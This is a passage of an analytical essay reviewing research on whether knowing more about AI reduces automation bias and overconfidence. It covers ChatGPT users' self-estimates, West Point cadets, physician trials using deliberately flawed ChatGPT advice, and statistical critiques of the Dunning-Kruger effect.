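Here Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and it turns a skill of zero into one half. The bias, *b*, shifts everyone's estimate, upwards if it is positive. The noise, *σ*, determines how closely estimates follow skill. When *σ* is 1, estimates differ from skill only by the bias. When *σ* is above 1, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate more and strong ones overestimate less or underestimate. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if *b* is above 0 and *σ* is above 1.

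The first experiment's comparison group was 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues. The model's central values were *b* = 0.23 and *σ* = 1.78 for this group, and *b* = 0.45 and *σ* = 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. Putting these values into the formula gives the following expected estimates.

| True level, out of 20 | Expected estimate without AI | Expected estimate with ChatGPT |
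|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, the weak performer overestimates their score by 2.7 questions and the strong performer underestimates theirs by 1.5, which is the classic pattern. With ChatGPT, all three performers overestimate their scores. The strong performer overestimates by less only because the scale ends at 20.

The second experiment had its own comparison group, and its results were less striking. The noise was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without, but the plausible ranges overlap. The bias was no larger with AI (0.63) than without (0.75). In the first experiment, the bias was about twice as large with AI, but that comparison was with another team's participants.

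The relation between skill and overestimation also changed less in the raw numbers than the word "vanished" suggests. In the second experiment, people's estimates of their scores were higher by about 0.44 of a question for each additional right answer among ChatGPT users, and by about 0.29 among people working alone. If people judged themselves perfectly, the figure would be 1. Someone who got five more questions right than another person therefore overestimated by about 2.8 fewer questions with AI and 3.5 fewer without. Koch describes the relation as "flattened or eliminated", and these figures fit "flattened" better.

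The model can show no Dunning-Kruger effect in such data because it attributes much of the pattern to luck. Luck in a score produces regression to the mean, which can look like a Dunning-Kruger effect. Someone with a 65% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly will average 13 but often get 11 or 15. If each person has the same chance on every question, luck accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores among ChatGPT users in the second experiment, compared with about two fifths among people without AI.

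But if luck explains most of the variation in scores among ChatGPT users, their underlying skill hardly varied, and the experiment was unlikely to show whether skilled people judged themselves more accurately. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 participants scored 14, 15 or 16.

The assumption about luck doesn't fit these scores well either. If everyone had an independent 65% chance on each question, about 11 of the 246 people would have scored 17 or more, but none did. This is probably because people asked the same chatbot the same questions and often repeated its mistakes. If so, the "skill" in the model is mostly ChatGPT's, with some gained when people corrected it and some lost when they wrongly overruled it. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they write that AI may have made participants equally skilled but still unaware of how they were doing, which is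 a narrower claim than that AI removes the Dunning-Kruger effect.

### Better models and other tasks

The size of the overestimation depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4o working alone averaged 13.65 out of 20 over 100 runs, slightly better than the people who used it. After the test, participants thought it would have scored 17.7 alone, more than they claimed for themselves. Someone who copies every answer from GPT-4o and assumes that it gets 17.7 right will overestimate their own score by about four questions. If they instead copy a model that gets 19 right, the same assumption will lead them to underestimate their score by more than one question.

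This affects the finding about literacy too. If people with more technical understanding give higher estimates because they think more highly of AI, their estimates will be less accurate when the AI is weaker than they suppose and more accurate when it is stronger. The correlation with overestimation could stay at 0.2 even if the self-rated experts came to judge their results more accurately than other people did.

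In a later experiment with newer models, an overlapping team gave 559 people ten law-school questions, chosen so that GPT-5 and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, each got exactly five right (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*, preprint). Some participants saw only the AI's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and some had to go through the full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

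| What participants saw | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (GPT-5) | 6.2 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Summary and answer (GPT-5) | 6.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Full reasoning, then answer (gpt-oss-20b) | 5.5 | 7.9 | 2.4 |

The groups' estimates barely differ. The last group overestimated most because its members did worse and didn't notice. People thought they had got about 80% right, close to the 83% and 86% in the earlier experiments, even though the AI's accuracy had fallen from 68% to 50%. The people and questions changed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people's estimates depend more on their general impression of working with AI than on how well a particular session went. Participants who found the exchange more interesting and exciting overestimated more, even after the analysis allowed for how much they trusted the AI.

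*Explaining Too Much?* also supports the link with self-rated competence. After the task, participants rated how well they plan, monitor and evaluate their own thinking when they work with AI. Higher ratings went with more overestimation. The correlation was 0.18, and each standard deviation increase in the rating went with a little under 0.4 of a question more overestimation, out of ten questions. About a third of that increase came from lower scores rather than higher estimates, a larger proportion than in the earlier experiments. *Explaining Too Much?* says this "largely replicates" the earlier result, but the replication is loose because the questionnaire asked about people's habits when using AI, not about how AI works. Participants also filled it in after estimating their scores, so a feeling that the session had gone well could have raised both their estimates and their ratings.

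Studies of other tasks give a more mixed picture of overestimation in general. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people tried to remember whether they or an AI had come up with ideas, and whether they or the AI had elaborated on them. They overestimated how well they remembered who came up with the ideas, but judged almost correctly how well they remembered who elaborated on them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) concerns a different error, overestimating how much AI will help. Participants predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5.

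On the six-question final test in *Designing Against Deskilling*, by contrast, people who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 of a question, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.5. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. If people can underestimate themselves by this much, the four-question overestimation on the law-school test must be partly due to the test itself, perhaps because its wrong answers are designed to look plausible.

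These three experiments are evidence about how often people misjudge themselves, but they don't show whether people who know more about AI misjudge themselves more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an evaluation of an AI literacy workshop, addresses that question more directly. Students' ratings of their own competence with generative AI predicted neither how well they managed their use of a language model in a science task nor how well they did on the task.

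## The case that more AI knowledge means less automation bias

The usual argument for teaching people about AI is that if they know how a system fails, they should know when to check it. Automation bias should therefore fall as knowledge rises. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends user education for this reason. People often over-rely on language models without realising that a model can give inconsistent explanations, or explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Teaching could correct this. The paper also suggests giving people plain summaries of how well a system is likely to perform, since few users know what 85% on a technical benchmark means for them.

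Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft experiment, makes a broader version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear weapons. He describes three stages in people's expectations of a new technology. At first they expect more than it can do, which leads to automation bias. After some disappointments they expect too little, even though the technology has improved. Eventually, through knowledge and experience, they learn what to expect. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. A user who expects 95% will check it too rarely, and one who expects 60% will overrule it too often. Learning the true figure should help both users, so on this view education reduces both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

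Horowitz cites the aircraft experiment in support, although its reported result was an inverted U. He summarises it as showing that low levels of knowledge and experience lead to overconfidence in AI, and concludes that more of both can reduce automation bias. His summary leaves out the people at the bottom of the scale, who switched less than those just above them. Without them, switching only falls as knowledge and experience increase. The two views therefore differ mainly on what happens when people go from knowing nothing to knowing a little. If ordinary adults are already near the peak, as the unadjusted 2022 averages suggest, then on both views a good course would help most of the people who take it.

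### West Point cadets and the public

The most direct evidence for steady improvement comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. A course director emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

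The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Officers under pressure to decide quickly might defer to machines, but West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and how to use military technology responsibly. The cadets did know more about AI than the public, averaging 0.41 on the AI background index against the public's 0.25 and scoring about twice as high on its knowledge questions.

The next table covers only the easier rounds with AI advice.

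| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Coded as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they have a different denominator. The raw 9.0% is a share of all the rounds, including those when the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, or roughly 796 for the public, and 143 is 18% of 796. The same calculation gives about 8% for the cadets. Adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background barely changed either figure.

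The cadets did much better on this measure, although their rate is based on only 20 errors. Their attitudes also fit the idea of a well-informed user. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but those who disagreed that it is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points. Among the public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 points.

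The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was said to be. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described testing as unfinished, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. The cadets were sensible to use the description, since they had no other information about an adviser's quality. It did not help them here, because both kinds of adviser were right only half the time.

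### Whether the cadets rejected as much good advice

Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would also show less algorithm aversion, but concluded that they did not, because the two groups' rates were almost the same. That conclusion depends on how the researchers counted rejections.

Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but judging by their totals, they seem to have also included rounds in which it agreed. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people should have had about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice and 236 cadets about 524. The reported totals are 1,592 and 516, roughly twice what they should be if the table included only disagreements.

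The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the respondent. The coding seems to have counted every kept answer as a rejection of the AI's advice, even when the respondent had already identified the aircraft correctly and the AI confirmed it. This would explain the strange result that, if half the advice was right, both groups "rejected" about 90% of it.

The mistake matters more for the cadets, who were probably right more often before they saw any advice. In practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. If both groups' first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the public started with a wrong answer in about 382 of the 796 rounds with right advice and corrected about 78 of those answers, or 20%. The cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of 258 rounds and corrected about 29, or roughly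 half.

These figures are rough. The practice rounds had clear images and no time limit, so the cadets' first answers were probably less accurate in the test. If they had been right only half the time, they would have accepted about 22% of the corrections, no less than the public did. The small counts also depend on the AI having been right in exactly half the rounds. Even so, the nearly equal percentages are only weak evidence that cadets and the public were equally averse to good advice. The cadets may have been better both at accepting good advice and at resisting bad advice, as Horowitz's account of calibration would predict.

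### Knowledge of AI did not explain the difference

Cadets knew more about AI and followed bad advice less often, but their knowledge may not be the reason. Kahn and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 870 easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. The regression compares people who differ in AI background but are otherwise similar.

The odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower for cadets (coefficient −0.937). People with more AI background followed slightly more wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), but the estimate is so much smaller than its standard error that it is indistinguishable from zero.

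The estimate's 95% confidence interval, about −0.16 to 0.30, is narrow enough to be informative. The size of the standard errors suggests that Kahn and colleagues rescaled the index so that one unit equals one standard deviation, or about 0.16 on the original scale, which is also the difference between the two groups' averages. If so, raising the public's AI background to the cadets' level would at best reduce the public's rate of following wrong advice from 18% to 16%, and might raise it to 23%. The cadets' rate was ten percentage points lower than the public's, so a linear effect of AI background can explain only a small part of the difference.

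Adjusting for attitudes to AI could hide an effect of knowledge if knowledge works by changing those attitudes. But attitudes did not predict following wrong advice either, so the adjustment probably hid little of any such effect.

The regression does not rule out a curve, because Kahn and colleagues reported no squared term, and a straight line fitted to an inverted U can be flat if the rise and fall cancel out. They place the cadets further along the 2022 curve, towards good calibration. But the fitted version of that curve peaks at an AI background of about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, so cadets should have been among the people most likely to switch answers. Kahn and colleagues changed the weights in the index, but the cadets would still have averaged about 0.39 under the old weights. The unadjusted averages peak near 0.22, which would put the cadets past the peak. However,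 the 2022 curve covers all changes of answer, while the cadets' main advantage was in resisting wrong advice.

### Other differences between cadets and the public

The most obvious alternative explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public's 52% in practice is barely better than chance. Someone who can see that a wingtip is the wrong shape has much more reason to overrule an adviser than someone who cannot tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

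The regression adjusts for practice scores, which did not predict following wrong advice. But each score comes from only five questions, each with two possible answers. If everyone in the public sample had the same 52% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would produce about four fifths of the variation in their scores. The score is therefore a poor measure of any one person's skill, and adjusting for it removes only a small part of the effect that skill might have. The group averages, which were 25 points apart, are much more reliable because they combine hundreds of people.

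Research on radiologists also suggests that experience with the task matters. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that all three experience groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestions were correct.

Military training could have helped the cadets in other ways. They had completed basic training and expected to make decisions of this kind in their careers, so they may have taken the exercise more seriously. They also earned bonus points for completing the survey. The points were worth only 0.1% of the course, but people may answer a course director's request more carefully than an invitation to a public survey.

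The samples also differed by nationality and year. The comparison group came from the public in nine countries, and Kahn and colleagues matched it to the cadets only on age and university attendance. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made many more people familiar with AI errors. Kahn and colleagues say greater exposure to AI since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher background scores. About 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public, but this is a less likely explanation because sex did not predict following wrong advice in the regression.

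Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference, but they conclude that the results suggest education can reduce such biases. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), makes a stronger claim, although the study did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

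An easy next step would be to compare cadets with each other, such as first-year with final-year cadets, or those who have taken a course in AI with those who have not. These groups would share much of the same selection process and military life, so they would differ in fewer other ways than a West Point cadet and a student in Tokyo.

### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

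Evidence from people other than cadets also supports the case for steady improvement. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Six of the studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, so people could not raise their scores simply by overrating their own knowledge.

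In one study, 1,006 Americans, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, took a 25-question test about AI. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe, designing a business plan or recommending what to do on a date. Each additional correct answer was associated with a 0.10-point shift towards preferring the human. Someone who scored one standard deviation (about 4.6 questions) above average leaned nearly half a point further towards the human than the average person.

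The result surprised most people. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI are keener to use it because it seems more magical to them. If a program writes a funny story, a person who knows little about AI may imagine that it has a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who understands how it finds patterns in text is less impressed. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored low on knowledge of AI found it more magical and awe-inspiring. They also thought it less capable and feared it more, yet were slightly keener to use it. Their keenness therefore did not come from overestimating what AI could do, as the usual account of overconfident beginners would suggest.

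If keenness to use AI makes people more likely to accept its advice, these studies support the view that automation bias falls as knowledge of AI rises. They also challenge Horowitz and Kahn's idea that people who know the least about AI are wary of it. But Tully and colleagues fitted straight lines, and a downward line could hide a small group of wary people among those who know least.

The seventh study adds a further complication, because the link between AI knowledge and preference for AI depended on the task. Researchers asked 1,006 people about ten pairs of tasks from the same fields. One task in each pair seemed to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and the other did not, such as checking the piece's facts. Each person saw only one kind of task. Each additional right answer on a 17-question test went with a preference for AI that was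 0.12 points lower for the tasks that seemed to need human qualities and 0.08 points higher for the others.

Identifying an aircraft from the shape of its wings is more like checking facts than writing an opinion piece. If the pattern carries over, people who know more about AI should be more willing to rely on it for the aircraft task. Their reliance might be sensible, since AI may well be better at such tasks, but it would not support a general rule that knowing more about AI reduces reliance on it.

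Preferring AI for a task is also different from following its mistakes, and Tully and colleagues did not test how participants responded to right and wrong advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a closer test. Participants switched answers 48% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and 34% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. People with experience of AI accepted slightly fewer useful corrections than people without it (47.1% against 51.0%). Someone who becomes less willing to listen to AI will follow less bad advice, but may also miss some good advice.

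### Trials involving people with AI training

Tully and colleagues measured AI literacy rather than trying to change it, because meaningful change is difficult in a short time. They call for research on whether teaching people about AI makes them more or less receptive to it. Before ChatGPT appeared, Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, had already studied how lessons in machine learning affect ordinary people's reliance on such models.

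*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, also summarised in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious medical cases. The trial randomly assigned each physician to receive either error-free suggestions from ChatGPT or suggestions that included deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did.

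The training was relevant to the test. It covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Yet the physicians who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse. In the newsletter *AI-Rx*, Patel reports average scores of 73.3% for that group and 84.9% for the other. He also reports a 14-point reduction, which may be an adjusted figure, since the averages differ by only 11.6 points. The errors affected three of the six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed suggestions lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points on average.

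Twenty hours of instruction did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. But the trial cannot establish Patel's conclusion that automation bias "isn't an education problem", because all the physicians had received the training. Both groups could consult ChatGPT, and they differed in the quality of its suggestions. Untrained physicians might have lost 40 points on the affected cases, which would mean the course helped a great deal, or the same 23 as the trained ones, which would mean it did nothing. They might even have lost less, as the theory of the dangerous beginner would predict.

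The protocol, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, suggests one reason why education might have limited effects. It mentions long shifts and reduced vigilance among the conditions that could lead doctors to accept bad suggestions uncritically. A tired doctor may know that ChatGPT makes mistakes and still fail to look for them.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether more specific information helps. The researchers gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. All the physicians were offered the flawed advice, whereas half of those in the earlier trial had received only good advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for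 each case. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families.

Physicians who received this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher. They had already had AI training, which suggests that a general course leaves room for improvement. Doctors who know that a chatbot sometimes makes things up still can't tell from that alone which of the six answers is wrong, and the traffic light gave them some indication. The treatment group received both the traffic light and the benchmark figure, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

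The improvement also may not all reflect better judgment, because a physician could score higher by following the traffic light without thinking any harder about the patient. Following the light may be worthwhile if it is reliable, but it replaces reliance on one AI with reliance on three others. When all four models make the same mistake, the physician is no better protected than before.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* comes closer to testing instruction itself, because it compares students who attended a school workshop with students who did not. Those who attended were better at managing their use of a language model in a science task. One measure was whether they accepted a suggested prompt that left out information the task required. Noticing what is missing from a prompt may prevent a bad answer, but it is a different skill from recognising a bad answer after the model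 has given it.

Class timetables determined who attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability or other ways. The groups had rated their own use of generative AI similarly beforehand, which is some reassurance. All the students came from one school and took the test two days after the workshop. The study is therefore modest evidence that a short course can help straight away, contrary to the fear that a little instruction only makes people careless. It does not show whether the benefit lasts or whether students would reject more wrong answers.

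Medical educators are trying a similar approach. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot in a diagnostic exercise. According to the paper, research on automation bias at this stage of medical training is still limited.

To test whether automation bias falls steadily as people learn more about AI, a study would need to randomly assign people to at least three amounts of teaching, say none, two hours and 20 hours, and then give everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Comparing two groups would be enough to find out whether a particular course works, but not whether bias falls steadily or rises before it falls.

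## The case that Dunning-Kruger patterns are largely statistical

Horowitz and Kahn call their curve a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, while Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the effect disappears when people use ChatGPT. But critics have argued since at least 2002 that the graph behind the effect would look much the same if skilled and unskilled people judged themselves equally well. *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, lists several papers that make this argument and says their message isn't getting through.

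### The 1999 studies and their graph

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In one, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of seven professional comedians, after dropping an eighth whose ratings did not agree with the others'. Another study tested logic and a third tested grammar, each with 20 questions. The last used ten puzzles in which students chose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that cards with a vowel on the front have an odd number on the back.

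After each test, students estimated their percentile, the share of their peers they outranked. In all but the humour study, they also estimated how many questions they got right. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score, then plotted each quarter's average actual and estimated percentiles. The line for actual percentiles has to climb steeply because the scores determine the quarters. The line for estimates was much flatter and sat mostly above the middle of the scale, so the two lines were far apart for the bottom quarter and crossed near the top one.

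| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's percentile (actual / own estimate of ability) | Bottom quarter's score (actual / estimate) | Top quarter's score (actual / estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 / 58 | not asked | not asked |
| Logic, 20 questions | 45 | 12 / 68 | 9.6 / 14.2 | 16.9 / 14.0 |
| Grammar, 20 questions | 84 | 10 / 67 | 9.2 / 12.9 | 16.4 / 16.9 |
| Card puzzles, 10 questions | 140 | 13 / 55 | 0.3 / 5.5 | 10 / about 9 |

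Kruger and Dunning proposed that unskilled people carry a "dual burden": they make mistakes, and they lack the knowledge that would let them notice.

Percentiles make the errors of the bottom quarter look especially large. Fortune (2023) points out that people in the bottom quarter outrank only 12.5% of their peers on average, so a typical member who claims to be average is 37.5 points too high. The errors are less lopsided when people estimate their scores instead. In the logic study, the weakest and strongest students both guessed scores of about 14, which was 4.6 questions too high for the weakest and 2.9 too low for the strongest. Neither group seems to have had much idea how well it had done.

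### The same graph from equal self-insight

A small calculation shows how such a graph can arise when nobody has worse insight than anybody else. Measure scores and estimates in standard deviations from the average score, and let each person's estimate be

estimate = 0.5 + 0.3 × score + random error

The 0.3 is the correlation between estimates and scores, the 0.5 is a bit of flattery that everyone adds, and the random error has the same spread for everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom quarter averages −1.27 and the top quarter +1.27. Their average estimates are then

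bottom quarter: 0.5 + 0.3 × (−1.27) = +0.12

top quarter: 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.27 = +0.88

The worst performers overestimate themselves by 1.39 standard deviations, while the best underestimate themselves by 0.39. The worst performers therefore place themselves 0.12 standard deviations above the average, at about the 55th percentile. This is close to the 58th percentile that the bottom quarter claimed for their ability to recognise what is funny.

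Regression to the mean accounts for the flat line. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Without the added 0.5, the bottom quarter would estimate −0.38 and the top quarter +0.38, and their errors would be equal and opposite. The added 0.5 represents the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are above average. In one survey, 94% of college professors rated their own performance above average. The 0.5 raises all the estimates, which makes the error larger at the bottom and smaller at the top.

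Luck is one reason for the imperfect correlation. Suppose a student who usually gets 13 questions out of 20 right has a bad day and gets 10, but estimates 13. She knows her usual ability exactly, yet she appears on the graph as a low scorer who overestimated herself. The British Psychological Society article calls this "double dipping", because the same score determines both her group and the size of her error.

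The other reason is that people don't know how well they have done. Someone with little to go on will guess near a typical score, which is too high for a weak performer and too low for a strong one. This error has consequences when a weak performer is in charge of something. In the calculation above, though, people at every skill level know equally little about how well they did. Poor performers do overestimate themselves, but the statistical critique challenges the claim that they do so because they are worse than others at judging themselves.

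*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a popular essay, goes further and concludes that the effect has nothing to do with psychology, because random numbers reproduce it. They do, because overestimation is the estimate minus the score, so plotting it against the score puts the score on both axes. But random estimates describe people who have no idea how well they did, and that would be a striking psychological fact. If people knew their scores exactly, overestimation would be zero in every quarter and the graph would show no effect.

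### The critics' evidence

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002), Krueger and Mueller repeated the comparison and again found that low scorers overestimated their standing while high scorers slightly underestimated theirs. None of the variables they tested as possible measures of metacognitive skill explained the link between low scores and inflated estimates. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, the errors of low and high scorers were no longer lopsided. This matches the calculation above, in which a lopsided graph requires both effects.

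Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) varied the difficulty of the task. On moderately difficult tasks, the best and worst performers judged their standing about equally accurately, and on harder tasks the best performers misjudged theirs more. If poor performers lacked insight, they should have misjudged their standing more than good performers at every level of difficulty. The formula gives the same reversal when 0.5 is subtracted instead of added, to reflect people's tendency to think they have done worse than others on a very hard test. The bottom quarter then estimates −0.88, which is 0.39 too high, and the top quarter estimates −0.12, which is 1.39 too low. Burson and colleagues called this a noise-plus-bias model, with the same noise and the same bias for everyone.

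Difficulty affects estimated scores and estimated ranks in opposite ways. According to Moore and Healy, people overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, and on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. *Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2021) gives an example of the hard-task pattern. Its 169 participants took a seven-question test on which the obvious answers are wrong.

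| Quarter | People | Average score | Average estimate | Spread of estimates (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70 | 0.56 | 4.81 | 1.13 |
| Second | 50 | 2.00 | 4.94 | 0.98 |
| Third | 37 | 3.00 | 4.68 | 1.18 |
| Highest | 12 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 1.05 |

Every group guessed about five correct answers. The lowest group therefore overestimated by more than four questions and the highest by one, which the usual graph would show as a strong Dunning-Kruger effect. But the top group's smaller error is poor evidence that its members knew more about their own performance, because their scores happened to be closest to the guess that every group made.

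Nuhfer and colleagues (2016, 2017) used random numbers to simulate scores and self-estimates that were imperfectly correlated. When they plotted these in several ways, the Dunning-Kruger pattern appeared. Ackerman and colleagues had earlier produced a similar graph from simulated data with a correlation of 0.19, as Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) note in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*. The graph alone therefore cannot establish Kruger and Dunning's 1999 explanation. The simulations don't rule that explanation out, since the pattern may have more than one cause.

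A fairer test looks for patterns that would not appear if everyone had equal insight. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), who call the effect "(mostly) a statistical artefact", proposed two. If low performers have less insight, their estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend, which the Glejser test can detect. The trend should also curve, because estimates would follow actual ability more closely among skilled people than among unskilled ones. Regression to the mean alone gives a straight line and an even scatter. In a general community sample, Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less support for the effect with these methods than the 1999 graph suggests.

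The 1999 figures allow a rough version of the second test. In the grammar study, a straight line through the bottom quarter (score 9.2, estimate 12.9) and the top quarter (16.4, 16.9) predicts an estimate of 15.2 at the overall average score of 13.3. The actual average estimate was also 15.2, so there is no sign of a bend. In the card-puzzle study, the same method predicts about 7.1, but the actual average was 6.6, which suggests that the line is flatter among weak performers. However, the bottom quarter had solved almost none of the puzzles, so they could hardly have guessed too low, which would also flatten the line.

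Neither test is decisive. If unskilled people all wrongly believed they had done fairly well, their estimates would vary very little even though none of them had any insight. Failing to find a bend could also mean that the sample was too small. Still, results seem to depend on the method. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* (2022), using the conventional comparison of quarters, found the pattern in three of the four areas of intelligence it examined, all except numerical ability. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) reports little evidence of the pattern for creativity and raises the same concerns about sorting people into quarters.

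Researchers can also remove the double dipping by measuring skill separately. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), participants first solved a set of reasoning puzzles that measured their baseline skill. They then solved more puzzles and estimated how they had done on those, so an unlucky baseline score could no longer make someone's test estimate look too high. In its subtitle, the paper describes its result as an "empirical refutation" of the dual-burden account.

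### How much the ends of the scale matter

Magnus and Peresetsky offer a different statistical explanation, based on the limits of the grading scale. Someone who deserves 97 out of 100 can guess at most three points too high but many points too low, while someone who deserves 3 can guess at most three points too low but many points too high. Magnus and Peresetsky tested this on 665 students at an economics college in Moscow, who predicted their grade on a statistics exam after answering the first part but before seeing the second. Students earned a bonus point if their prediction was within three points of their grade.

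Magnus and Peresetsky model each student's predicted grade as the actual grade plus random noise. If the noise would take a prediction below 0 or above 100, the model places it a random distance inside that limit, because no student predicts exactly 0 or 100. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact.

Magnus and Peresetsky's own estimates make the explanation look weaker. They first estimated the noise from the students' individual predictions and got about 12.7 points. With that much noise, the model implies that students with a grade of 5 will predict about 14 on average, those with 20 will predict about 21, and those with 40 will predict 40. The limits therefore matter only for students close to them. To match the curve in the data closely, they had to fit the noise to it, which raised the estimate to about 30 points. Yet the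 students' actual prediction errors had a standard deviation of only 13.

The limits probably matter for the 1999 card puzzles, where the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 out of 10. They do not explain well why grammar students who scored 9 out of 20 thought they had scored 13.

### What Kruger and Dunning can say in reply

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the regression objection in their original paper. One of their answers was that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters misjudge themselves equally, but the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large. That gap rules out regression alone, but not regression combined with the better-than-average effect.

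Their training experiment answers the regression objection better. After the card puzzles, they randomly chose half of the 140 students to spend about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems, while the others did an unrelated task. All the students then went back over their answers and estimated their scores again. Among the bottom quarter, the 19 trained students cut their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, close to their actual average score. The 18 untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression cannot explain this difference, because both groups had equally poor scores and the training was assigned at random.

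So learning how to do a task can reveal mistakes people had missed. But these puzzles suit that explanation unusually well, because people who don't know the method tend to get nearly all of them wrong without realising it. The experiment doesn't show how much the same mechanism contributes to the graph for grammar or humour, where weak students get plenty of answers right.

The grammar study also produced a result that regression does not easily explain. Several weeks later, Kruger and Dunning asked the bottom and top quarters to mark five other students' tests. The top quarter's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter's. After seeing these tests, the top students correctly raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom students did not lower theirs. The groups were small, at 19 and 17 people, but the result supports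 the idea that people need to know grammar to recognise good grammar.

Their statistical evidence that poor metacognition links low scores to inflated estimates is less convincing. Students marked each of their own answers as right or wrong, and the number they marked correctly was the measure of metacognitive skill. For a student who solved none of the ten puzzles, the supposed cause and its effect are the same number. If that student marks six answers as right, they have misjudged six answers and overestimated their score by six.

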